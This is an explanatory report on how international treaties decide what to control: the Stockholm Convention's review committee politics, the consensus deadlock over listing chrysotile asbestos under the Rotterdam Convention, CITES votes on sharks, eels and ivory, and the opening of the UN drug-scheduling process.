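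The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments can object earlier, through the experts they nominate to the committee. A chemical that divides the committee may stay under review for years without the COP ever receiving a recommendation it could reject. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, another group of industrial chemicals, were under review for ten years before the committee recommended listing them. Members had to vote to advance the pesticide endosulfan at all three stages between 2008 and 2010, and the COP listed it in 2011.

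Some members openly speak for governments. In the 2024 debate on chlorpyrifos, Sierra Leone's member asked for an exemption for maize, saying that he represented 52 countries and was waiting for details from his ministry. Cameroon's member asked for one for cotton, an important crop there, and had his reservations recorded in the meeting report. Neither member got his exemption, because a working group had already concluded that both crops had affordable alternatives to chlorpyrifos.

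That outcome also supports the committee. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, told members that exemptions needed a scientific basis and held up China's written submissions as an example. A government that wanted an exemption had to produce evidence, or its request could fail. But this favours countries with the staff and laboratories to gather evidence. Kenya's member asked how experts from countries without these could be expected to provide it.

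A dispute in autumn 2025 shows how much a few members can delay a review. Switzerland had proposed listing brominated dioxins and related compounds in Annex C, and they had passed the screening in 2024. These compounds form when people burn or recycle certain plastics. The committee's Swiss member drafted the risk profile. As many as 4,200 variants are possible, most with little or no data, so the member inferred their toxicity partly from that of the chlorinated dioxins already listed.

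Many members wanted to move to the next stage, but those from India, China and the Maldives said the evidence had not convinced them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). India's member quoted studies that called for more research. Dawson ruled that the meeting could not discuss these studies because they were not in the draft and nobody else had reviewed them. He also reminded members that uncertainty alone should not stop the proposal. The committee still deferred its decision and asked for more information on the link between long-range transport and human health. Its rules allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and supporters may well have had enough votes.

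The objections had some scientific basis. Even the Swiss drafter acknowledged that the data were fragmented. An observer from the United States thought the evidence was sufficient for the more heavily halogenated variants and suggested narrowing the proposal to those. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a member who asks for more data is being careful or protecting an industry. IPEN blamed "a few individuals" for blocking progress.

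Politics can also affect who sits on the committee. At the 2025 COP, the Central and Eastern European countries could not agree on their nominees for the terms beginning in May 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the meeting then lacked a quorum to resolve the matter. The COP filled 15 seats, all with experts from the other regions.

The one-year deferral will delay the dioxin proposal by at least two years. If the committee had adopted the risk profile in 2025, it could have finished the Annex F evaluation in 2026, in time for the next COP. The Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties* (2026) gives the dates of that COP as 19 to 30 April 2027, in Panama City. The earliest realistic opportunity for a listing is now the following COP, due in 2029.

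The committee had a revised profile on its agenda when it met in Rome from 21 to 25 September 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026). It also had two new nominations to screen, both flame retardants used in plastics. Norway had proposed DBDPE, and the European Union had proposed TBPH. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* notes that, according to Norway's nomination, use of DBDPE has grown largely because companies adopted it in place of decaBDE, a flame retardant that the COP listed in 2017.

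## Why has chrysotile asbestos never been listed under the Rotterdam Convention?

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has never been listed under the Rotterdam Convention because listing requires consensus and a few governments object every time. The conference of the parties accepted in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, but it did not agree to list it then or at any of the nine meetings since. In May 2025, six parties opposed the listing and more than 30 spoke for it.

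### What a listing would do

Listing a chemical in Annex III of the convention starts the prior informed consent procedure, under which each importing country decides whether to accept the chemical. A listing is not a ban. The secretariat sends every party a guidance document on the chemical, and the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* then gives each party nine months to reply. A party can also send an interim answer, for instance to ask for help in evaluating the chemical. If chrysotile were listed, Russia could still sell it to any country willing to accept it.

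A party that bans or severely restricts a chemical must notify the secretariat within 90 days. Once there are complete notifications from two regions, the chemical goes to the Chemical Review Committee, which has 31 experts. The committee checks the notifications against the criteria in Annex II and, if they meet the criteria, drafts a guidance document and recommends a listing. One delegate pointed out in 2025 that the committee does not have to make a new assessment of the chemical's risks, according to the draft meeting report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025).

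### Ten meetings without agreement

The table shows who opposed listing chrysotile at five of the ten meetings. The COP also failed to agree at the other five, in 2008, 2013, 2015, 2019 and 2022. *Chrysotile on Ice* (Renner, 2007) names the objectors of 2006. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes a UN spokesman who named some of the objectors of 2011, and Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* covers 2017. The last two rows come from *Summary of the Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties* (Allan, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) and *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025).

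| Year | Opponents of the listing |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Several, including Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | Six parties |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia (Zimbabwe asked for a deferral) |

Kyrgyzstan is the only country named in all four lists, and the rest of the group has changed. Iran objected in 2006 but spoke for the listing in 2025. Belarus, which the COP welcomed as a new party in 2025, opposed the listing at the same meeting. Canada used to be a prominent objector, and its government funded the Chrysotile Institute, which defended the mineral's use. In 2012, as its own asbestos mining was ending, Canada announced that it would stop opposing the listing. Chrysotile still was not listed, because any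 one of the remaining objectors could block it.

Several of the objectors have a commercial stake in chrysotile. Russia and Kazakhstan account for up to 70% of the world's asbestos production, according to Chemistry World. Renner cites a 2005 estimate that trade in chrysotile was worth $600 million a year. In 2025, Belarus, India, Kyrgyzstan and Laos told the COP that chrysotile mattered to their economies, and an employers' group from Kazakhstan spoke of jobs in the cement industry. This trade is a small part of the world economy but important to a few exporters, who can block a listing because the COP decides by consensus.

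### The case against listing

The objectors argue that chrysotile is less dangerous than amphibole asbestos, the other family of asbestos minerals, which is already in Annex III. Renner reported that Clément Godbout, then president of the Chrysotile Institute, blamed the high rates of cancer and lung disease on amphibole fibres and on old practices such as spraying asbestos onto walls. The International Chrysotile Association adds that the body gets rid of chrysotile more easily. Arthur Frank, a public health scientist who has testified in hundreds of asbestos lawsuits, replies that fibres which leave the lungs sooner may still stay in the body. The WHO holds that chrysotile causes several cancers, including lung cancer, and the lung disease asbestosis.

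Chrysotile could be less potent than other types of asbestos and still cause cancer. In 2025, Russia and Kyrgyzstan told the COP that there was no evidence of harm, a view that the overwhelming majority of health experts reject. The death tolls that campaigners cite, roughly 180,000 to 200,000 a year, cover every type of asbestos, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from chrysotile. A lack of recorded cases in a country is also weak evidence that chrysotile is safe, because the diseases take 20 to 40 years to appear. Thomas Kraus, a German specialist in occupational medicine, told Chemistry World that India, Pakistan and Russia keep no registers of exposed workers.

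Producers also argue for "controlled use", saying that workers can handle chrysotile safely in dense cement products and that poorer countries need cheap water pipes. An international alliance of chrysotile workers' unions made this case to the COP in 2025. Supporters of the listing pointed to the informal workers who handle waste from old buildings, often long after any controls on use have ended.

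Even if controlled use works, that is a better reason to list chrysotile than to leave it out, because an importing country has to know about a hazard to control it. The Swiss labour charity Solidar Suisse and several unions told the COP that the industry cites the failure to list chrysotile as a sign that it is safe, and uses that failure to avoid health labels.

A more serious objection is that buyers treat a listing as a ban. For pesticides, the link between listings and bans can be traced. International guidelines from the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization use an Annex III listing as one criterion for calling a pesticide "highly hazardous". The Global Framework on Chemicals, a voluntary agreement, aims to end the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. IISD's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape* notes that a listing could therefore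 contribute to efforts to ban a pesticide worldwide. Brazil told the COP in 2025 that private certification schemes were using the link to justify automatic bans. Argentina said that its farmers were losing access to markets because they could not certify their produce.

In reply, the EU cites a study of four pesticides that found no conclusive evidence that a listing affected prices or trade. Observers at the 2025 meeting added that the main certifiers had marked the proposed chemicals as hazardous without waiting for the COP. The study's sample is small, and inconclusive evidence does not rule out an effect, but the governments that report losses have not documented them systematically.

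This argument is weaker for chrysotile, which is not a pesticide and so can't get the "highly hazardous" label. Its exporters have more reason to worry that importing governments will read the guidance document and refuse the shipments, as the convention is meant to let them do.

### How other blocked chemicals have fared

The COP had ten chemicals to consider in 2025. It listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, and put off the other eight. It had accepted in 2015 that fenthion met the criteria and in 2017 that carbosulfan did, so the listings came ten and eight years later.

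The Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggests that these two were listed because the countries that had blocked them were users, whereas producer countries are blocking almost all the others. Some African countries sprayed fenthion on quelea, a bird that eats crops, and earlier objectors had worried about the lack of alternatives. Before the 2025 meeting, the secretariat held a webinar on other ways to control the birds. Allan and colleagues reported that one observer wondered whether such support had changed minds, although delegates were unsure of the reason. If the observer was right, technical help can persuade a country that uses a chemical, though it is less likely to persuade one that earns money by exporting it.

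The COP refused to list chlorpyrifos only days after the Stockholm parties had agreed to eliminate it. Russia disputed that the pesticide met the listing criteria. Other delegates said their countries needed it against locusts and termites, or to protect bananas, rice and maize. The COP also did not list mercury or the fumigant methyl bromide, partly because some delegates thought listing them would duplicate existing controls under the Minamata Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

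The EU told the COP that it already asks every importing country for explicit consent before exporting chlorpyrifos, and that the arrangement works well. An exporter can therefore follow the procedure without a listing. This is unlikely to happen with chrysotile, because the largest producers are among those resisting the procedure.

### Attempts to allow a vote

The COP's rules of procedure include a sentence that would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when consensus fails. It has always been in square brackets, meaning the parties have not agreed to it. According to the Secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions' *Rules of Procedure* (2014), the parties can amend these rules only by consensus, so one government can keep the brackets in place. Removing them would still not allow a vote on listing chrysotile, because the convention overrides the rules of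 procedure and its Article 22 requires consensus for changes to Annex III.

The parties can amend Article 22, like the rest of the main text, by a three-quarters vote, but three-quarters of all parties must then ratify the change, and it binds only those that accept it. In October 2016, twelve African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority add chemicals to Annex III. The COP discussed the proposal in 2017, and it was no longer under consideration by the end of the 2019 meeting, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. At that meeting, the parties voted to create an annex on compliance, ending 15 years of negotiations, according to SPREP's *The Chemicals Treaties (BRS Treaties)*. The convention allows a vote on a new annex of that kind, but not on additions to Annex III.

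In May 2023, Switzerland, Australia and 12 other countries made a more ambitious proposal to the COP, a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the COP could not agree to list. Parties that ratified the change could add a chemical by a three-quarters vote among themselves. They would then need the importing country's explicit consent before exporting it, even to a country that had not ratified.

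An exporter that stayed out of the amendment would have no new duties, according to PAN UK's *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention*, a brochure by the amendment's sponsors. Russia and Kazakhstan could therefore have kept exporting chrysotile as before, but their customers would at least have had an official guidance document on its hazards.

On 12 May, Nigeria called for a vote on the proposal, starting a process that took six hours. Russia twice challenged the president's decision to hold a vote, and both challenges went to a secret ballot. The president won with 90 and then 95 of 141 votes. In the final secret ballot, 92 of 132 parties (70%) supported Annex VIII, short of the 99 it needed. Abstentions don't count, so Annex VIII would have passed if ten of the 40 opponents had abstained.

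Opposition to Annex VIII went well beyond the six parties that were blocking chrysotile. According to Allan and colleagues' summary, thirty governments had asked to defer the proposal. They included Argentina, Brazil, Iran and Malaysia, which all spoke for listing chrysotile two years later, and Kenya and Lesotho, which had co-sponsored the 2016 proposal to allow voting. The ballot was secret, so their individual votes are unknown, but a government may well want chrysotile listed and still want to keep its power to block future listings.

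In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed ending the deadlock by dropping from the agenda any item that the COP had discussed at three consecutive meetings without a result. A party could bring the item back only with updated notifications and new data. Chrysotile would have been an obvious candidate for removal. Many delegates objected, and some suggested holding a vote after three failed meetings instead. The proposal, which would itself have needed consensus, was withdrawn.

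### Does consensus protect the treaty or disable it?

Defenders of consensus say it protects countries that a majority could otherwise outvote. After the 2023 ballot, India pointed out that the 40 opponents represented more than half the world's population. China argued that making a minority submit to a majority on matters of substance harms all parties. These arguments are somewhat persuasive for Annex III, because a listing there binds every party, with no opt-out. Consensus may also help in practice, because the procedure depends on exporting governments to make their companies respect importers' decisions, and a government that had lost the vote might enforce them half-heartedly.

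The same points are weaker against Annex VIII, which would have bound only the parties that ratified it. As Solidar Suisse's *Fact Check Booklet* (2023) stressed, consensus would still have applied to Annex III. Opponents relied more on legal and practical objections. China said the proposal in effect amended Annex III and therefore needed consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had changed the text too much to meet the six-month notice rule. Others feared that two lists would cause confusion.

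Opponents also argued that the convention was working, since Annex III had grown to 54 chemicals by 2023. But half of those were in the original treaty, and in 2023 the COP listed only one of the seven chemicals it considered. The 2025 listings show that parties can eventually reach consensus when objectors' concerns are about finding alternatives.

The consensus rule has mostly protected exporters' sales of chrysotile, while importing countries have gone without information they could have used to make their own decisions. A listing imposes only a light legal burden, so it is hard to justify giving each party a veto. Chrysotile is due to come before the COP again in April 2027, and a single objection will still be enough to block its listing.

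## How does CITES decide on commercially valuable species?

CITES parties decide by a two-thirds vote, often in a secret ballot. They receive expert advice but don't have to follow it. They can therefore restrict a trade over the objections of the countries that profit from it. At the COP in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, the parties adopted a series of shark and ray proposals that Japan and China opposed. At the same meeting, they rejected controls on eels by 100 votes to 35.

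### What each appendix does to trade

Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction. A shipment needs permits from both the exporting and the importing country, and the importing country can't issue one if the purpose is mainly commercial.

Appendix II is for species that could become threatened if nobody controlled the trade. Commercial trade can continue, but before the exporting country issues a permit, its scientific authority has to advise that the export won't harm the species' survival. This advice is called a non-detriment finding.

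A country can add a species it already regulates at home to Appendix III without a vote, to get other countries' help in controlling trade in it. The three appendices cover about 40,900 species, most of them plants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025).

The parties can also keep a species in Appendix II but set its export quota for wild-caught commercial specimens at zero. They did this in 2025 for wedgefishes and giant guitarfishes, two groups of rays with valuable fins. Opponents of the guitarfish proposal complained that it amounted to an Appendix I listing.

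### How the votes work

The COP must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022) require the chair to put the proposal to a vote, where it needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

A single vote can decide whether a proposal gets the two-thirds majority it needs. In 2025, the parties listed guggul, a plant harvested for its resin, with 79 votes for and 39 against. They rejected a study of one of the listing criteria with 79 votes for and 40 against. The additional vote against had raised the number needed to pass from 79 to 80.

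A committee of all the parties debates each proposal before the plenary makes the final decision. In the plenary, one-third of those voting can reopen the debate, and a party can then offer a narrower version of the proposal, but not a broader one. The plenary reopened five rejected proposals in 2025 and adopted four of them in amended form. Tajikistan's proposal to list the striped hyena in Appendix I had received 75 votes in favour and 47 against, short of the required majority. Tajikistan asked for Appendix II instead, and the parties agreed by consensus.

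A vote is held by secret ballot if one party requests it and ten others support the request. At the 1985 meeting in Argentina, a single delegation could obtain a secret ballot, and the parties then raised the requirement to half of those present, according to SSN, a network of conservation groups. Secrecy can protect a small country from pressure by a large trading partner, but it also prevents citizens from checking how their government voted and encourages rumours that votes are for sale. Ivonne Higuero, the CITES secretary-general, said she had never seen proof of vote-buying, according to NewsDay's *Allegations of vote rigging at CITES refuse to die*.

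### How the order of voting can change the result

When proposals on the same species differ, the COP votes first on the one that would restrict trade the least. According to *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022), a report by CITES's Standing Committee, the secretariat suggested this order in 2002 so that the parties could tighten controls in stages and stop when they had done enough. But under the same rule, if adopting one proposal necessarily implies rejecting another, the parties do not vote on the second.

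In 2013, the parties adopted a milder proposal on Asian turtles, and under the prevailing reading of the rule, they could not then consider two stricter proposals to move the same animals to Appendix I. The countries behind the stricter proposals had to submit new ones in 2019 and 2022, according to CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), a working group's review of the rule.

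The order also affects how governments vote. Suppose 90% of the parties want a species in Appendix I, but none of them knows how many others agree. If the milder proposal comes up first, they will probably vote for it, because rejecting it might leave the species with no new protection. Under the 2013 reading, the milder proposal then passes and the stricter one is dropped, although nearly everyone preferred it. The stricter proposal would have passed if the COP had voted on it first.

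Some governments wanted to reverse the order, but the parties could not agree to do so in 2022. In 2025 they agreed that the chair must let every proposal on a species be introduced before the COP votes on any of them. They did not agree to an explicit rule that would let them adopt a mild restriction and then vote on a stricter one.

### The listing criteria

About 1,100 species were in the appendices when the convention took effect, before the parties had agreed on any criteria, according to CITES. The current criteria date from 1994. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* is the 2013 version, which the parties have since revised again. To qualify for Appendix I, a species must be affected by trade, or potentially affected, and meet at least one of three biological criteria:

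- **Small population.** The guideline is fewer than 5,000 wild individuals. There must also be another sign of risk, such as a continuing decline or most of the animals gathering in one place.
- **Restricted range.** The species lives in a small area and faces a further problem, such as fragmented or shrinking habitat.
- **Marked decline.** The population has fallen to between 5% and 30% of its historical level, or by at least half within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer.

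The trade criterion is easy to meet. It covers species that are only suspected of being in trade, and species with demonstrable potential demand abroad, if the trade could harm their survival in the wild.

A species qualifies for Appendix II if trade controls are needed to keep it from becoming eligible for Appendix I in the near future, which the resolution defines as five to ten years. It also qualifies if, without those controls, harvesting could reduce the population to a level that threatens its survival. Species that officials can't tell apart from listed ones can qualify under a separate criterion.

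The resolution describes all these figures as examples, because no single number suits both whales and orchids. When the evidence is uncertain, the parties should act in the best interest of the species, with measures proportionate to the risk. They should also be more cautious about loosening controls than about tightening them. A species in Appendix I must be monitored in Appendix II for at least two intervals between COPs before the parties can remove it from the appendices.

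### Why marine fish are treated differently

Fishery managers often reduce a fish population on purpose, to a level they expect to sustain large catches. CITES does not normally count this reduction as a decline. For commercially exploited aquatic species, a footnote to the criteria also narrows the range that counts as a marked historical decline, to between 5% and 20% of the original population remaining.

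The exact figure depends on how fast the species reproduces. It is 5–10% for highly productive species, 10–15% for moderately productive species and 15–20% for slow breeders, which include many sharks. A species may qualify for Appendix II when it is 5 to 10 percentage points above the relevant figure. A slow-breeding shark at 28% of its original numbers would therefore usually be too abundant for Appendix I but could be eligible for Appendix II.

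The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) convenes a panel of fisheries experts before each COP to test proposals against these criteria. For the 2025 meeting, the panel reviewed 11 proposals covering 48 species and another 52 that resemble them, according to Friedman (2025). The panel also comments on whether a listing is likely to help. Its advice does not bind the parties, and the CITES secretariat makes its own recommendations.

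The FAO panel and the CITES secretariat have sometimes disagreed. According to CITES, they gave conflicting advice before the 2007 COP because they interpreted a key passage of the criteria differently. In 2022 the panel found that many of the proposals for marine species did not meet the criteria, but the secretariat recommended listing. The parties adopted all six proposals, adding 119 species to Appendix II, nearly all of them sharks and rays (FAO 2023).

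Fishing companies resent this. The chair of their international coalition told World Fishing that CITES had promised in a 2006 agreement to respect FAO's expertise but was not doing so.

### Elephants, tuna and the first shark listings

In 1989 the parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I by 76 votes to 11, which ended the legal international trade in ivory. Several southern African countries with healthy herds wanted to keep selling ivory. The parties later returned the elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe to Appendix II under strict conditions, and allowed one-off sales of stockpiled ivory in 1999 and 2008.

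The 2008 sale still affects the debate. Critics say it revived demand and helped smugglers pass off illegal ivory as legal. In 2025 Namibia asked to sell its registered stocks and lost by 81 votes to 22, with 14 abstentions. Its supporters argued that the ban punishes countries for successful conservation and deprives them of money to continue it. Kenya, Senegal and other opponents feared that legal sales from Namibia would encourage poaching elsewhere.

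Atlantic bluefin tuna is the clearest case of the parties refusing to restrict a valuable trade. In 2010 Monaco proposed an Appendix I listing, and most members of the FAO panel thought the species met the criteria. Japan, which bought most of the catch, argued that the existing Atlantic tuna commission should manage the fishery. The proposal failed by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. The commission then enforced lower quotas, and the eastern stock recovered. Opponents of the listing could reasonably claim that the recovery proved them right, although the threat of a listing may have helped persuade the commission to act.

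Shark proposals also failed in 2010, but in 2013 the parties listed the oceanic whitetip shark in Appendix II by 92 votes to 42, hammerheads by 91 to 39 and the porbeagle by 93 to 39, with 8 abstentions in each vote. Each proposal passed with only a few votes more than it needed. According to FAO, the parties listed 20 species of sharks and rays in 2013 and 2016, including some that scientific assessments had found not to meet the criteria. In 2022 they added the rest of the requiem shark family by 88 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions.

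In 2025, the parties moved the oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I with 83% of the votes cast, up from 69% for its first listing.

### Why sharks won and eels lost in 2025

The table shows the main committee votes in Samarkand on commercially valuable animals. The plenary confirmed each result. CITES's *Acta resumida de la sexta sesión del Comité I* (2025), the official record of the session on 27 November, gives the same counts for the oceanic whitetip and the sea cucumbers. Same-day reporting by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) matches the count for eels.

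| Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Share of votes cast | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgefishes: zero export quota | 118–20–2 | 86% | China, Indonesia, Japan |
| Gulper sharks: Appendix II | 113–19–6 | 86% | Indonesia, Japan, Kyrgyzstan |
| Oceanic whitetip: Appendix I | 110–22–6 | 83% | China, Japan |
| Giant guitarfishes: zero export quota | 105–23–7 | 82% | Canada, China, Japan |
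| Six sea cucumbers: Appendix II | 50–76–9 | 40% | Australia, China, Indonesia, Japan |
| All eels of the genus *Anguilla*: Appendix II | 35–100–8 | 26% | Canada, China, Japan, United States |
| Namibian ivory: permission to sell | 22–81–14 | 21% | EU, Kenya, Senegal |

The voting procedure can't explain why the shark and eel proposals had different outcomes. The parties voted on both gulper sharks and eels by secret ballot, and both proposals included an 18-month delay before the listing took effect. The eel proposal was also milder than several of the shark proposals, because it would have required permits rather than ending commercial trade.

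A better explanation is that countries with these sharks and rays in their own waters asked for the listings. Panama, Ecuador, the Maldives, Benin and Senegal each introduced a shark or ray proposal, and Zimbabwe spoke for the African group in favour of listing the oceanic whitetip. The opponents were mainly large fishing nations, which had only one vote each.

When the EU, Panama and Honduras proposed listing all anguillid eels in Appendix II, important range states and consumers were on the same side. Japan eats eels, China farms them, and Canada and the United States catch young American eels. Only Monaco, the United Kingdom and Israel openly supported the proposal, according to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025).

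The EU's block of votes helped much less than its size suggests. The EU, its 27 member states and the UK declared that they had voted yes, so they may have cast 28 of the 35 votes in favour. Adding Monaco, Israel, Panama and Honduras would bring the total to 32. The proposers therefore won almost no votes beyond those of parties that had already spoken for the listing. The block is more useful for stopping proposals. When 135 parties vote, 46 can prevent a listing, and the EU has more than half of that number.

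Governments also disagreed about whether eels already had enough protection. The European eel has been in Appendix II since 2007, and the EU argued that officials can't reliably distinguish its young from those of other species. Opponents replied that rapid DNA tests can tell them apart and that other eel populations are healthy. In SeafoodSource's *CITES adds broad protections for sharks, nixes proposals on eels*, a Canadian industry group said that American eels number in the hundreds of millions and that counts of young eels in Nova Scotia have risen over three decades.

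The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses extinction risk, nevertheless classifies American and Japanese eels as endangered. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because a species can be numerous and still be far below its former level, and a rising count in one province is weak evidence of how the species is doing in the rest of its range.

Existing protection made it easier to accept listings for several of the sharks and rays. The oceanic whitetip, whale shark, manta rays and giant guitarfishes were already on the strictest list of the Convention on Migratory Species, which has 132 parties that also belong to CITES. Those governments had already promised to protect the animals, so a CITES listing added relatively little to their duties.

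The burden of permits probably mattered too. Eel farms depend entirely on young eels caught in the wild, and a listing would have required a permit and a non-detriment finding for every shipment of them across a border. The Canadian group said this would hurt First Nations seeking a larger share of the fishery and disrupt plans to move eel farming from China to North America. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can tell how many of the 100 opponents shared these concerns and how many only doubted the evidence.

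### Do votes follow commerce or the criteria?

Commercial interests seem to prevail under CITES when many governments share them or when the affected countries can persuade others to join them. The main buyers of bluefin tuna and eels, both lucrative trades, led the successful opposition to listing them. Japan, China and Indonesia also had commercial reasons to oppose the shark listings, but they lost by wide margins. Exporters need more than a third of the votes to block a listing under CITES, whereas a single exporter can block one under the Rotterdam Convention.

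Sea cucumbers provide the strongest evidence that the criteria help explain the parties' decisions. The FAO panel found that six species did not meet the Appendix II criteria, and the parties declined to list them. It found that a seventh, the golden sandfish, did meet the criteria, and the parties listed it by consensus. Japan and the Solomon Islands opposed that listing but chose not to force a vote. People fish and trade all seven species, so commercial value alone can't explain why the results differed.

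The parties followed the panel's advice less closely on sharks. The panel had advised that the oceanic whitetip did not meet the criteria for Appendix I and that smooth-hound sharks did not meet those for Appendix II, but the parties adopted both proposals. They did not necessarily ignore the science, because the criteria allow for judgement and tell governments to be cautious when the evidence is uncertain, while the FAO experts may demand clearer evidence of a decline.

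In 2025, whether a proposal would tighten or loosen controls was a better guide to its outcome. According to the outcomes in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, the parties adopted 31 of the 34 proposals to tighten controls, some after amendments, but only 5 of the 13 to loosen them. Three others were technical or mixed, and South Africa withdrew one. The three failed proposals to tighten controls concerned eels, sea cucumbers and rattlesnakes.

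These counts don't show that a proposal's direction caused its result, because governments choose which proposals to submit, and many of the successful ones covered animals or plants found in a single country that wanted them protected. But the vote on the peregrine falcon does suggest a reluctance to loosen controls. Canada proposed moving the bird to Appendix II, and supporters said it no longer met the biological criteria for Appendix I. BirdLife International told the parties that current data still put it in the category of least concern. The proposal lost by 74 votes to 61, even with a zero quota for wild-caught birds added as a compromise.

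Expert evidence can also favour countries that publish in English. The parties initially rejected the striped hyena proposal largely because analyses from the IUCN and TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, did not support it. Some of the evidence on population trends had appeared only in Russian. Several delegations said later that those who called the science insufficient may not have read what was available.

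### Does a listing help the species?

The effect of a listing is hard to measure because governments usually list species that are already declining. If the decline continues, the listing may have failed, or it may have prevented a worse decline. CITES also controls only international trade, so a listing does little against habitat loss, disease or hunting for local markets.

Kazakhstan's population of saiga, an antelope with valuable horns, rose from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025, and the parties then agreed to reopen limited trade. But they had set a zero export quota only in 2019, well after the recovery began, so the quota can't be the main cause. The earlier Appendix II listing may have helped, along with Kazakhstan's own protection of the herds.

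FishSec reports that the European eel has been critically endangered since 2008 and is not recovering, even though CITES listed it in 2007. Dams, pollution and disease also threaten eels, so trade controls alone might never have been enough. The oceanic whitetip shark spent 12 years in Appendix II before the parties decided to move it to Appendix I, which suggests that most of them did not think the first listing had worked.

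A listing can at least show how much trade there is. Before the giraffe entered Appendix II in 2019, only the United States had trade data, according to IFAW, an animal welfare group that wanted to keep the listing. CITES records since then contain more than 1,500 entries involving 37 exporting countries. The parties can use these records to help decide whether the controls are still needed, though the records don't show that giraffes are better off.

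## How are drugs placed under international control?

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs places drugs under international control by voting on them one at a time, usually on WHO's advice. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 member states, and their decisions bind every party to the drug treaties. In December 2020, the votes of 27 states changed how a treaty with more than 180 parties classifies cannabis.

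### What the schedules require

The Commission keeps lists under three treaties. The 1961 convention covers drugs with effects like those of opium, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention covers other mind-altering drugs, such as LSD and amphetamines. The 1988 convention covers precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make drugs. The table follows *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), with some familiar examples added.

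| List | What belongs on it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, Schedule I | Highly addictive drugs and substances convertible into them: morphine, cocaine, coca leaf | Licences, prescriptions, a permit for each international shipment |
| 1961, Schedule II | Drugs less liable to abuse: codeine | As for Schedule I, but prescriptions are optional |
| 1961, Schedule III | Medicines that contain listed drugs but are unlikely to be abused | Licences, but no permit for each shipment |
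| 1961, Schedule IV | Schedule I drugs considered particularly harmful: heroin | Schedule I duties, plus any special measures a government thinks necessary |
| 1971, Schedule I | High-risk substances with little or no medical value: LSD | Only scientific and very limited medical use, in approved establishments |
| 1971, Schedules II to IV | Substances with more medical value and, going down the list, less risk: amphetamine (II), diazepam (IV) | Licences and prescriptions, with lighter record-keeping further down |
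| 1988, Tables I and II | Precursors: ephedrine (I), acetone (II) | Monitoring of trade, labelled shipments, reports of suspicious orders |

The numbering is confusing, because Schedule IV is the strictest list in the 1961 convention and the mildest in the 1971 convention.

Under the 1961 convention, governments must also estimate how much of each drug their doctors and researchers will need, and keep manufacture and imports within those estimates. The convention's main text has separate rules for growing opium poppies, coca bushes and cannabis plants, so the Commission can't change those rules by amending a schedule.

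### The tests for listing

Under Article 3 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), WHO assesses a substance mainly by comparing it with drugs already on the list. It must find that the substance is liable to similar abuse and has similar ill effects, or that it is "convertible into a drug". In March 2024, for example, WHO told the Commission that butonitazene, a synthetic opioid, resembled opioids already under control and had effects comparable to morphine's, according to *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties (Tuesday morning)* (2024) on CND Blog, which publishes notes of the Commission's meetings.

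This comparison makes it easy to add close relatives of known drugs. But it also makes the original list the benchmark, and the governments that negotiated the treaty wrote that list.

The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) sets a fuller, two-part test. First, the substance must be able to cause dependence and affect the central nervous system in a way that leads to hallucinations or disturbs movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood. A substance also meets this first part if it can cause abuse and ill effects similar to those of a listed substance. Second, there must be enough evidence that people are abusing the substance, or are likely to, on a scale that justifies international control. WHO also assesses the substance's medical usefulness, which helps determine its schedule.

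For precursors, assessors decide whether traffickers frequently use the chemical and whether the resulting drugs cause problems serious enough for international action. The 1988 convention (UNODC, 1988) also requires them to consider the chemical's legal uses and how easily both industry and traffickers could replace it.

### From notification to review

A party or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by sending the UN Secretary-General a notification with supporting evidence. For precursors, the notification comes from a party or from the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 experts who monitor how governments carry out the treaties. The Secretary-General circulates the notification, and governments can comment.

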